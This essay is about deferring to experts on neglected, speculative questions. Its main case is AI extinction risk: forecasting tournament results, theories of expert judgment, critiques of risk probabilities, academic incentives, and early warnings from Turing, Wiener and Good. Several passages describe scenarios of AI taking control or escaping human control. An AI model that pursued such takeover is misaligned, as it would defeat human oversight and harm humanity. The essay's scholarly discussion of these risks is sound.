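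The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared superforecasters with experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who predicted the near future well had distinctive views about threats to humanity. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. The tournament had four stages and rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

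The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave a chance of 3 to 4 percent, roughly ten times as high. Both groups thought extinction from AI very unlikely this century, but with eight billion people alive, even a 0.38 percent chance amounts to about 30 million deaths on average.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been sifting the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially about events so distant that nobody will check their forecasts. They note that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about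 the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

This evidence fits their explanation but does not establish it. A person who sincerely thought AI would become dangerous only around 2050 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for 2100. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain this way and suggests that some of the worried participants had talked mostly to one another. Whatever the cause, the lack of movement in participants' views is discouraging for someone looking for a group to defer to. Beckstead's framework depends on estimating what trustworthy people would think after hearing the evidence, and in this tournament two trustworthy groups still disagreed about as much after many hours of argument as they had before.

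Forecasters with good records also disagree with each other. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong reputation, published much higher estimates of the risk from AI in September 2022, so an outsider who defers to successful forecasters still has to decide which ones.

### What the scores showed

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's questions were known, and the institute scored the answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

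| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result was two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all depended on how fast AI was improving, so someone who misjudged that would get all four wrong. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

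Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. In all these cases the superforecasters had expected less change than the experts, so they were more accurate only where technology advanced slowly.

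Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily explain. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile.

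When no expert community owns a question, that gap matters more than the tie between superforecasters and experts, because an outsider has to choose between good generalists and himself. If he is like most educated people, these scores suggest that he should choose the generalists. They are weaker evidence about someone who has studied one neglected question for years, since nobody scored such people separately.

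However, individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports Beckstead's preference for combining many opinions. But the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change formula, and no evidence that they beat the trend formula.

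The forecasters who were most accurate on the short-run questions were also about as worried about existential risk as the least accurate ones, so a person can't settle the dispute about extinction by following whoever has the best score so far.

### The record that generalists would need

To show that generalists are the better guide on unowned questions, researchers would need to compare generalists' forecasts with those of the outsiders who had studied each question most closely. The comparison would have to cover many questions that had no expert community at the time and that events later settled. The 38 scored questions don't allow this comparison, since most concerned subjects with specialists, such as hydrogen costs and AI test scores.

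The set would have to include strange warnings that came true as well as those that came to nothing, because anyone can look wise for years by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. Suppose generalists give each of a hundred unrelated warnings a 0.4 percent chance of coming true within ten years, and the people who raised them give each a 4 percent chance. If none comes true, the outcome is about 40 times as probable on the generalists' figures as on the warners'. If four come true, it is about 290 times as probable on the warners' figures. A single warning that comes to nothing is only 4 percent more probable on the generalists' figures, and is therefore almost no evidence about whom to trust.

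Since no one can wait until 2100, researchers look for earlier events on which the two sides disagree. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, then used their answers to write 75 forecasting questions about events that would be informative about the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has also used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It also planned a panel to track experts' predictions of AI progress over time. Repeated forecasts would show who changes their mind early and in the right direction, which matters a great deal if the complaint about elite common sense is that it is slow to change.

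The tournament's next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1, so the superforecasters would need many such successes to make up for one failure.

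## The view that nobody can answer such questions well

Pessimists doubt that anyone can answer an unowned question better than chance. People who hold the positions described so far all assume that somebody can, whether that is a careful outsider, a specialist from an adjacent field or a good forecaster. Pessimists think a question may have no experts because nobody could become an expert on it. If people learn nothing from practice and nobody can check an answer, an independent thinker is no better placed than anyone else.

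If the pessimists are right about a question, an outsider's own judgment has a likelihood ratio of 1, as do the opinions he declines to defer to, so he has no reason to trust either himself or the experts.

### What skilled judgment requires

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were impressively good. They expected to disagree when they worked together, but they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that intuition deserves trust only when two conditions are met. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

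A burning building probably shows signs that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. A stock trader also gets plenty of practice but can learn little from it, because share prices already reflect public information.

Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude from this that the task is impossible, because small accidents can redirect history. For example, they ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. However, a tie between experts and novices doesn't prove that nobody could do better, and superforecasters have since done unusually well over shorter periods.

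In some environments, experience makes people's judgment worse. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Someone who warns of a catastrophe could make a milder version of this mistake by treating every year without one as proof that the warnings worked.

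Confidence is a poor guide to whether a person has skill. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted. Knowledge of related matters can make misplaced confidence worse. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed and wrongly assume that she can also tell whether its shares are cheap.

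AI catastrophe fails both conditions, since nobody has seen one or practiced predicting one. But the conditions apply to intuition, and people can also reason explicitly. Formulas, for example, can use cues too weak for people to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies comparing formulas with the judgments of clinicians. The formulas did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in only 8. Building such a formula takes many similar cases and an outcome that researchers can measure, so researchers couldn't build one for AI catastrophe. The two conditions are therefore a good reason to distrust hunches about AI catastrophe, but a weaker reason to distrust an argument whose steps other people can check.

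### Where only experts can recognize experts

Even if a few people can judge a question well, others may be unable to find them. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if only an expert in it can recognize another expert. Novices cannot test people's skill in such a subject, either directly or through a linked subject.

Anyone can test an axe-thrower by handing him an axe. Few people can tell good particle physics from nonsense, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Moral expertise probably can't be tested in either of these ways, because recognizing good moral advice takes good moral judgment.

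The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are useless because novices can't identify them and other experts don't need them. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between complete novices and perfect experts. A student whose adviser keeps producing arguments that change his mind can reasonably conclude that the adviser is the better thinker.

But people on a cognitive island have to choose their experts using their own judgment, so their errors can grow. A member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably pick a moral adviser who makes him worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and he thinks it can trap people who are honest and work hard. Experts on an island can't settle public disputes either, because each side will choose different ones.

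AI catastrophe is closer to what Nguyen calls a "cognitive swamp" than to a perfect island. A swamp is a subject that outsiders can check only with great difficulty, such as high finance before the mortgage crash. Anyone can see whether a computer program solves a problem, and parts of the question about AI belong to fields with visible results. Someone who finds the warnings convincing will tend to think that the people issuing them reason well, and will become surer after reading more of their work. Reading the skeptics can have the same effect on someone who finds the warnings silly.

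### Lewis's counsel of despair

Lewis also concludes that some questions are hopeless. He imagines a subject split into many camps, where nobody can tell which camp is closest to the truth and even those with the best judgment and knowledge don't tend toward the right answer. For such a subject, he says, modesty offers "a counsel of despair." A newcomer will almost certainly fail, as the able people before him did. He allows that people may sometimes have to try anyway, but thinks they should expect to be wrong.

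Studying the subject for a while doesn't help much. Lewis gives the example of someone who reads macroeconomics for many months and becomes confident that one school is right. Economists who have studied the subject for years still disagree, so an observer learns almost nothing about which school is right from one more amateur taking a side. Lewis thinks the amateur should give that conclusion no more weight than the observer does.

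This argument works best for questions that many able people have tried to answer. If almost nobody has tried, a newcomer can't infer from past failures that he will fail too.

### Estimates of AI extinction risk

The most detailed pessimistic argument about AI concerns the use of probabilities in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor Sayash (2024) object to governments using estimates of extinction risk to justify measures that limit people's freedom, such as restricting the open release of AI models, because a government owes those people an explanation. They don't object to estimates made for academic or private purposes. They think a forecaster can persuade a skeptic to accept a probability in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction risk from AI.

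Inductive estimates rely on similar past events, which forecasters call a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains that deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either, because there are too few to establish a trend, and any trend would describe current technology instead of the future systems people fear.

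Deductive estimates rely on a trustworthy model of how the event would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids, with some help from induction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Researchers have no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will manage AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts based on the brain's computing power much shakier than the asteroid model, and these forecasts omit whether people would lose control of AI.

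Subjective estimates rely on the forecaster's own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers." They cite a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. The 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters. The forecasters' reasons were often ordinary speculation, such as that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

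A forecaster with a good record might deserve trust without giving reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure skill at predicting very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the two predict separate sets of events with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

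Those numbers are so large because the test mixes a few rare events with many common ones. Researchers could instead ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and those estimates were right, the chance that none would happen is only about 5 percent. A large tendency to exaggerate would therefore show up after a few hundred questions. The harder problem, which such a test wouldn't solve, is showing that skill with other rare events carries over to AI extinction.

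Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. They deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a good principle for governments, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

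### A decision still has to be made

A government that declines to estimate a risk must still choose what to do about it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the danger is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk, and they promise to argue for this in a later essay. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

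In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus also defends using probabilities for unique events. Hickman says that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. As with bets on AI progress, though, a good record may not carry over to predicting extinction.

A government often needs only a rough estimate. A risk researcher quoted in AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first asking how high the risk would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The rule is worthwhile if the chance without the rule is above 0.02 percent, so people who put it at 0.4 percent and people who put it at 3 percent can both support the rule. If the rule cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2 percent and their disagreement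 would matter.

This method has two weaknesses. First, someone has to estimate how much the rule would reduce the risk, which may be as hard as estimating the risk itself. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that companies make AI controllable partly because customers want it, so nobody can say what the risk would be without any safety work. Second, the method fails if a person counts extinction as an infinite loss, because every threshold then falls to zero and any danger with the slightest chance of ending humanity seems to justify any expense.

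### Whether not knowing means being safe

Some people say that nobody knows what AI will do, then assume that it will probably be fine. In 2023 Scott Alexander accused the economist Tyler Cowen of this mistake, which he called the safe uncertainty fallacy. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many and thought people should go ahead with AI. Alexander pointed out that if astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, but that uncertainty would not be reassuring.

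Cowen could answer that any specific prediction about a radical technology is unlikely to come true, but extinction covers many specific predictions. If there were a thousand mutually exclusive ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total chance would be 10 percent. Humanity could also survive in many ways, so counting scenarios doesn't settle the matter.

History doesn't settle the question either, because different comparisons give opposite answers. People have made many major inventions and none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander replied to this argument that one could just as well look at human evolution, in which more intelligent species repeatedly replaced the less intelligent ones they came from. That comparison suggests a risk near 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor use this difficulty to question high estimates, but it counts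 equally against confident low ones.

Alexander also said that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. This is less convincing, because the answer depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, so complete ignorance doesn't support any particular number. If the possibilities are extinction and survival, extinction gets 50 percent. If they are extinction, decline, stagnation and progress, it gets 25 percent.

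However, a person with a wide range of estimates should use the average, rather than the middle one, when weighing costs against benefits. Suppose she thinks the risk lies somewhere between one in a million and one in ten, and finds each tenfold step in between equally plausible. The middle of her range is about 0.03 percent, but her average is about 0.9 percent, nearly 30 times as high, because the few high possibilities raise the average far more than the low ones reduce it.

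### Neglected and intractable questions

A question is neglected if people could answer it much better with a modest amount of work that nobody has done. It is intractable if able people would still be about as uncertain after a great deal of work. Either kind may have no experts, so the absence of experts doesn't show which kind a question is.

Lewis treated how much good a doctor does as a neglected question. He couldn't be sure of his figure, but data and statistical methods were available, and one person's work produced an estimate that others could criticize. Kahneman and Klein describe a clearer success. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell when babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, but they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which hadn't yet appeared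 in the medical literature. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training program.

Several signs help to tell the two kinds apart:

| | Probably neglected | Probably intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Past effort | Few people have tried | Many able people have tried for years |
| Evidence | Useful data or a sound theory exists, but nobody has applied it | There are no similar cases and no reliable theory |
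| Feedback | Some predictions can soon prove wrong | The outcome is far off, or nobody could learn from it |
| Early work | Estimates move closer together | Everyone stays near their starting point |
| Checking an answer | Outsiders can test at least part of it | Only people who already agree find it convincing |

A question about an unprecedented event can still be tractable. Lewis mentions someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether explosives could become many orders of magnitude more powerful. No such weapon had ever existed, and specialists in explosives would generally have said no, but physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes because they had a theory that applied.

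Past effort can also mislead, because a question that a hundred people have argued about may still be neglected if none of them has collected data. A better test is to have two people study it separately for a month and compare their estimates before and after. If they start at 1 and 40 percent and finish at 8 and 12 percent, and each can name the evidence that changed their estimate, more work is probably worthwhile. If their estimates don't change, another month of the same work probably won't help. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both relied on the same few authors.

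Some parts of a question can be easier to answer than others, just as weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Researchers can study how much computing power AI needs or how well computer defenses work, and outsiders can test some of their conclusions. The overall probability of AI catastrophe looks much harder to estimate, since four months of discussion in the tournament barely changed anyone's estimate. This may change, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that better-justified estimates are possible in theory, but they don't expect them soon.

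Early work on a neglected question can also mislead later researchers. Lewis studied global catastrophic biological risks, a subject so new that researchers had not yet settled on a basic approach. He worried that the views of the first people to work on it, right or wrong, would shape what later researchers believed.

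## Why disciplines leave speculative questions alone

Academics publish little on questions that cross several disciplines and concern events decades away. They may have considered such questions and judged them to be without substance or too hard to answer. They may also have avoided them because the work would harm their careers, however good it was. How much their silence counts against a warning of catastrophe depends on which of these explanations is right.

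### Currie's argument

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie argues that modern science is badly organized for studying threats to humanity's existence. He pictures research as a search through possible solutions, which is cold when researchers work outward from what they already believe and hot when they leap to distant possibilities. Most people continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9, for example, but a hotter searcher might try 11, which would be right if the numbers after 1 were the odd primes.

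Currie follows another philosopher, Kyle Stanford, in tracing the caution of modern science to three historical changes. Science became a profession in the nineteenth century, so scientists depended on their colleagues' approval for a living. After the Second World War, governments began to award money through peer review, which favors projects with predictable results. Large laboratories then made senior scientists responsible for the careers of many junior ones, which gave them a good reason to avoid risky projects.

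Currie accepts that cold searches may be best for most problems. He calls a science well-adapted when its standards and rewards suit the problem it studies. The risks he has in mind are unprecedented, complex and improbable, and they involve several disciplines, so he thinks they need hot searches that scientists have little incentive to make.

He describes his case as informal, and he had colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose field would gain from the changes he wants. He also accepts that a community of cautious people can search widely if they start from different places. How strongly incentives hold researchers back is therefore an empirical question, and researchers have tried to measure the effect for several of the mechanisms he describes.

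### Specialization

University departments mostly hire people to work on their discipline's central problems, and Currie notes that the discipline's leading journals mostly publish work on those problems. Someone who works between two disciplines may be of little use to either.

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua examined all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to Australia's main program for basic research in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016). Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. The researchers used these answers to score each proposal from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even split among very different fields. A project joining biologists and artists would score higher than one joining biochemists and geneticists. On their fitted line, the chance of funding falls from about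 20.5 percent at a score of 0 to 14.7 percent at a score of 1. The pattern remained after they allowed for the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university.

The lower funding rate for interdisciplinary proposals could reflect prejudice or good judgment. Bammer suggests in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* that reviewers from one discipline may be ill-equipped to assess how a project will combine several. But Bromham and colleagues allow that interdisciplinary proposals may be weaker on average, since people from different fields need time to develop a common language. Ryan Hill and colleagues reported a related "pivot penalty" in *Nature* in 2025, finding that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. The reason is similarly unclear, since colleagues may ignore newcomers or newcomers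 may know less about the field.

The Australian penalty is also too small to explain near-total silence. It removes just under three in ten of the most interdisciplinary projects that would otherwise be funded. If such projects met an equal penalty at five stages, such as hiring, funding, publication, promotion and grant renewal, about a fifth would still get through all five. However, the study covers only people who applied, and some researchers may not have applied because they expected to fail.

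### Peer review within fields

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 medical researchers received 15 of the 150 proposals, chosen at random and with the names removed, and scored each one's likely impact from 1 to 10.

Specialists scored proposals more harshly than outsiders did, probably because they noticed more of the flaws. Reviewers who had never published on the disease area gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had, and reviewers whose expertise was furthest from a proposal scored it about a point higher than those whose expertise was closest.

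The reviewers also marked down very novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. From the 689 reviews with enough information, they estimated that the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth, and a little novelty raised a proposal's score. The results didn't fit the theory that reviewers were protecting their own interests. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misread ideas outside their familiar framework.

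They could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty, so they can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. Their finding about specialists also makes the Australian result harder to interpret, because if reviewers unfamiliar with a field are more generous, unfamiliarity alone shouldn't make interdisciplinary proposals fail. One possible explanation is that such proposals are often novel too. Another is that two branches of medicine are much closer together than biology and art.

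*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews several studies of grant selection. One of them, by Veugelers and colleagues (2022), found that the European Research Council's selection process penalized high-risk research. The review concludes that funders are poor at recognizing novel proposals, especially from less established scholars. According to research that Boudreau and colleagues cite, applicants abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject.

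### Career timing

Novel research may pay off too late to help the person who did it. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 for 14 years. They called an article novel if it cited journals that no earlier article had cited together, and highly novel if it ranked in the top 1 percent of its field for novelty. Only 11 percent of the articles were novel.

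Over the full period, highly novel articles had 40 percent higher odds of being among the most cited 1 percent in their field. But in the first three years they were less likely than ordinary articles to be in that group, and moderately novel articles took at least nine years to gain an advantage. Highly novel work also appeared in journals with an 18 percent lower impact factor (how often other articles cite a journal). Novel articles that became highly cited often did so only in other fields, whose members don't vote on the author's promotion.

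A young researcher can seldom wait nine years. Currie cites a 2017 *Nature* editorial, which reported that only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students would get a permanent university post. Professors with tenure can wait, and some do turn to speculative questions, but most carry on with the work they trained for. Habit or a low opinion of the questions must therefore matter as well as timing.

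The reward for waiting is also modest. If an ordinary article has a 1 percent chance of becoming a big hit, a highly novel one has about a 1.4 percent chance. These figures exclude novel projects that were never published. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to sort one journal's articles by whether their theory, method or results were new. Articles with only new results got more citations than those that were new in all three ways. The classification may contain errors, and other journals may differ, but the result suggests that readers prefer surprising findings reached by familiar methods. Such findings are hard to produce on a question that has no familiar methods.

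### Risk and missing data

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how often biomedical researchers take risks. They collected 6,455,756 article abstracts and counted two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of the links repeated a known link, 12.4 percent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 percent involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares hardly changed, even though untried links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 at the start of the period and 188 to 1 at the end.

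Risky work earned more citations when it succeeded:

| Type of project | Average citations | Success rate needed to match a familiar project that succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.4 | 80% |
| A new link between known chemicals | 11.0 | 61% |
| A new chemical | 12.9 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed this often. If they are right, a researcher who wants citations should stick to familiar topics. They couldn't check, because failed projects don't produce articles. They found that the winners of 137 scientific prizes took more risks than their colleagues, so the hope of fame may lead some people to take risks. In a companion study, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues found similar caution, with most researchers staying close to a few well-known molecules.

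An event that has never happened is a riskier research topic than a new chemical, because there may be nothing to measure. Currie points out that asteroids and volcanoes at least leave traces in rock. An economist who took up AI catastrophe in 2010 would have had no dataset and probably no article by the end of the year.

This reason for silence has something to do with merit, since a lack of data is a good reason to expect slow progress. But silence for this reason is almost no evidence about whether advanced AI was going to be dangerous, because the data would have been missing in 2010 either way.

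### Fear of ridicule

A scientist who discusses human extinction may look unserious because it is the subject of many films. Currie takes the term "reputation trap" from the philosopher Huw Price, who argues that even casual, open-minded interest in a disreputable idea can damage a scientist's reputation. Other scientists then keep away, and the idea never gets the attention that might make it respectable.

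Specialists in a new technology have another reason to stay quiet. Currie notes that researchers and money can leave a field quickly if it begins to look illegitimate. These specialists, who are best placed to notice a danger, may therefore lose the most by mentioning it.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for the others because Currie does not measure how many people ridicule deters. Ridicule can also be deserved. For example, it discourages people from designing perpetual-motion machines, which does no harm to physics.

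### Undone science and dung beetles

Sociologists such as Scott Frickel and David Hess use the term "undone science" for research that nobody funds or completes although groups outside the universities think it is needed. For example, people who live near a chemical plant may want a study of local illnesses, but the company doesn't want to pay for one and the residents can't afford to. A gap in the literature may reflect who has money to commission research rather than what scientists believe. On this view, work on human extinction is at a special disadvantage, because most of the people it would benefit haven't been born.

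The term implies that the missing research would be worth doing, which skeptics of a speculative warning deny. Astrologers could make the same complaint about the lack of research on horoscopes. Residents near a factory can at least point to sick neighbors as evidence that research is needed.

Nick Bostrom compared numbers of academic papers and found far more about dung beetles than about human extinction. The comparison shows that academic effort doesn't follow how much is at stake, but it can't show why. Dung beetles are easy to catch and useful to farmers, and a zoologist can finish a study of them in a season. The count would be much the same whether extinction was a promising subject that scholars had overlooked or a hopeless one they had sensibly avoided.

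Such a count also depends on the search terms. A search for "human extinction" may miss papers on nuclear winter or asteroid impacts and include papers on the Neanderthals. A more useful count would compare subjects that are about equally hard to study, or include papers that journals rejected.

### Speculative fields that thrive

Universities do support some research on remote and unusual questions. Cosmologists study the origin of the universe, a single event that nobody can repeat. Climate scientists combine physics, chemistry, biology and economics to make projections for the end of the century. Astronomers search for signals from extraterrestrial civilizations, a subject at least as easy to ridicule as dangerous machines.

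Cosmology, climate science and the search for extraterrestrial signals show that distance in time, mixed disciplines and a faintly comic subject don't always keep academics away. All three have something to measure. Cosmologists can check a theory against light that has traveled for billions of years, climate scientists can test their models on past temperatures, and astronomers searching for signals can report a result even when they detect nothing. The search for signals is a weaker example, though, because Congress ended NASA's funding for it in 1993, and private donors have paid for much of it since.

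The comparison suggests that academics stayed away from the question of AI catastrophe before 2015 more because they lacked data and methods than because of ridicule or specialization. If so, their silence mostly reflected how hard the question was to study. That is some reason to doubt that an outsider could answer it well, but little reason to think that the danger was unreal.

Reviewers' caution is also useful, since most strange ideas are wrong. Suppose 10 of 200 very novel proposals are sound, and reviewers reject half of the sound ones and 90 percent of the rest. They will fund 5 sound proposals and 19 unsound ones, so 21 percent of the funded proposals will be sound, compared with 5 percent of all the proposals. But they will also reject 5 sound proposals. About 3 percent of the rejected proposals will be sound, which is not much lower than the original 5 percent, so even a rejection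 is fairly weak evidence against an idea, and an idea that nobody has submitted hasn't had even that much scrutiny.

Strict reviewing may also improve the work that passes. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) draws on the review files that *Nature Communications* makes public. But the association in its title concerns articles that the journal published, so it doesn't show how many good ideas equally demanding reviewers rejected.

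### A study that could separate the explanations

All the studies of funding and citations are limited because they measure what happens to unusual work but not how good the work would have been. Researchers could avoid this problem by removing the career penalties and observing what specialists choose to do.

Researchers might offer several hundred specialists from adjacent fields a choice of three research questions: an ordinary problem in the specialist's own discipline, a speculative warning, and a decoy that an independent panel had already found to be empty. Half the specialists, chosen at random, would get five years' salary, guaranteed publication and the right to remain anonymous. Without the decoy, the results would mean little, because some people will work on anything if the pay is good.

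If incentives explain the neglect, the guarantees should raise the share of people choosing the warning much more than the share choosing the decoy. For example, the first might rise from 2 to 30 percent and the second from 2 to 5 percent. If specialists think the warning is as empty as the decoy, both shares should rise by about the same amount.

Before choosing, each specialist would privately estimate how likely the warning was to be true and how likely five years of work was to produce a useful answer. A specialist who gave the warning a 10 percent chance of being true and the work a 1 percent chance of success would avoid the question because it was intractable. One who gave the warning a one-in-a-million chance would be rejecting the warning itself, and an outsider should give that opinion more weight if the specialist could explain it.

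A funder could run a cheaper version by funding a random sample of the speculative proposals its reviewers rejected. Ten years later, specialists who didn't know which proposals had been rejected could compare the results of those projects with the results of the accepted ones. If the rejected projects did about as well, the funder would know its reviewers had been turning away good work.

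## Whether AI catastrophe had an expert community before 2015

Nobody ran an experiment on this question before 2015, so the main evidence is the historical record. Outsiders who trusted their own judgment about AI catastrophe often said that no expert community owned the question. Their claim should be judged by four tests: whether people studied the question for a living, criticized one another's work by shared methods, gained by being right, and got their findings to others.

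### Early warnings from scientists

The earliest warnings came from eminent scientists. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC radio program whose regular panelists included two mathematicians and a philosopher. Information Age, a technology magazine, quotes him as saying that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Few people could have read the talk afterward. The journal that printed it after his death described it as "otherwise not readily available."

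Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned readers of the journal *Science* in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines might develop strategies too quickly for their programmers to follow. He imagined a machine that learned to fight by playing war games. If the rules of the game didn't match what its country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country didn't survive.

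In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then build a more intelligent one, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. He expected the first such machine by 2000 and thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reports that Good's article was largely unappreciated at the time.

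Two polls show how AI specialists saw these ideas. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists by the AI researcher Donald Michie. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. The second poll, at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, drew 123 votes on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41 percent were for more than 50 years and 41 percent were for never.

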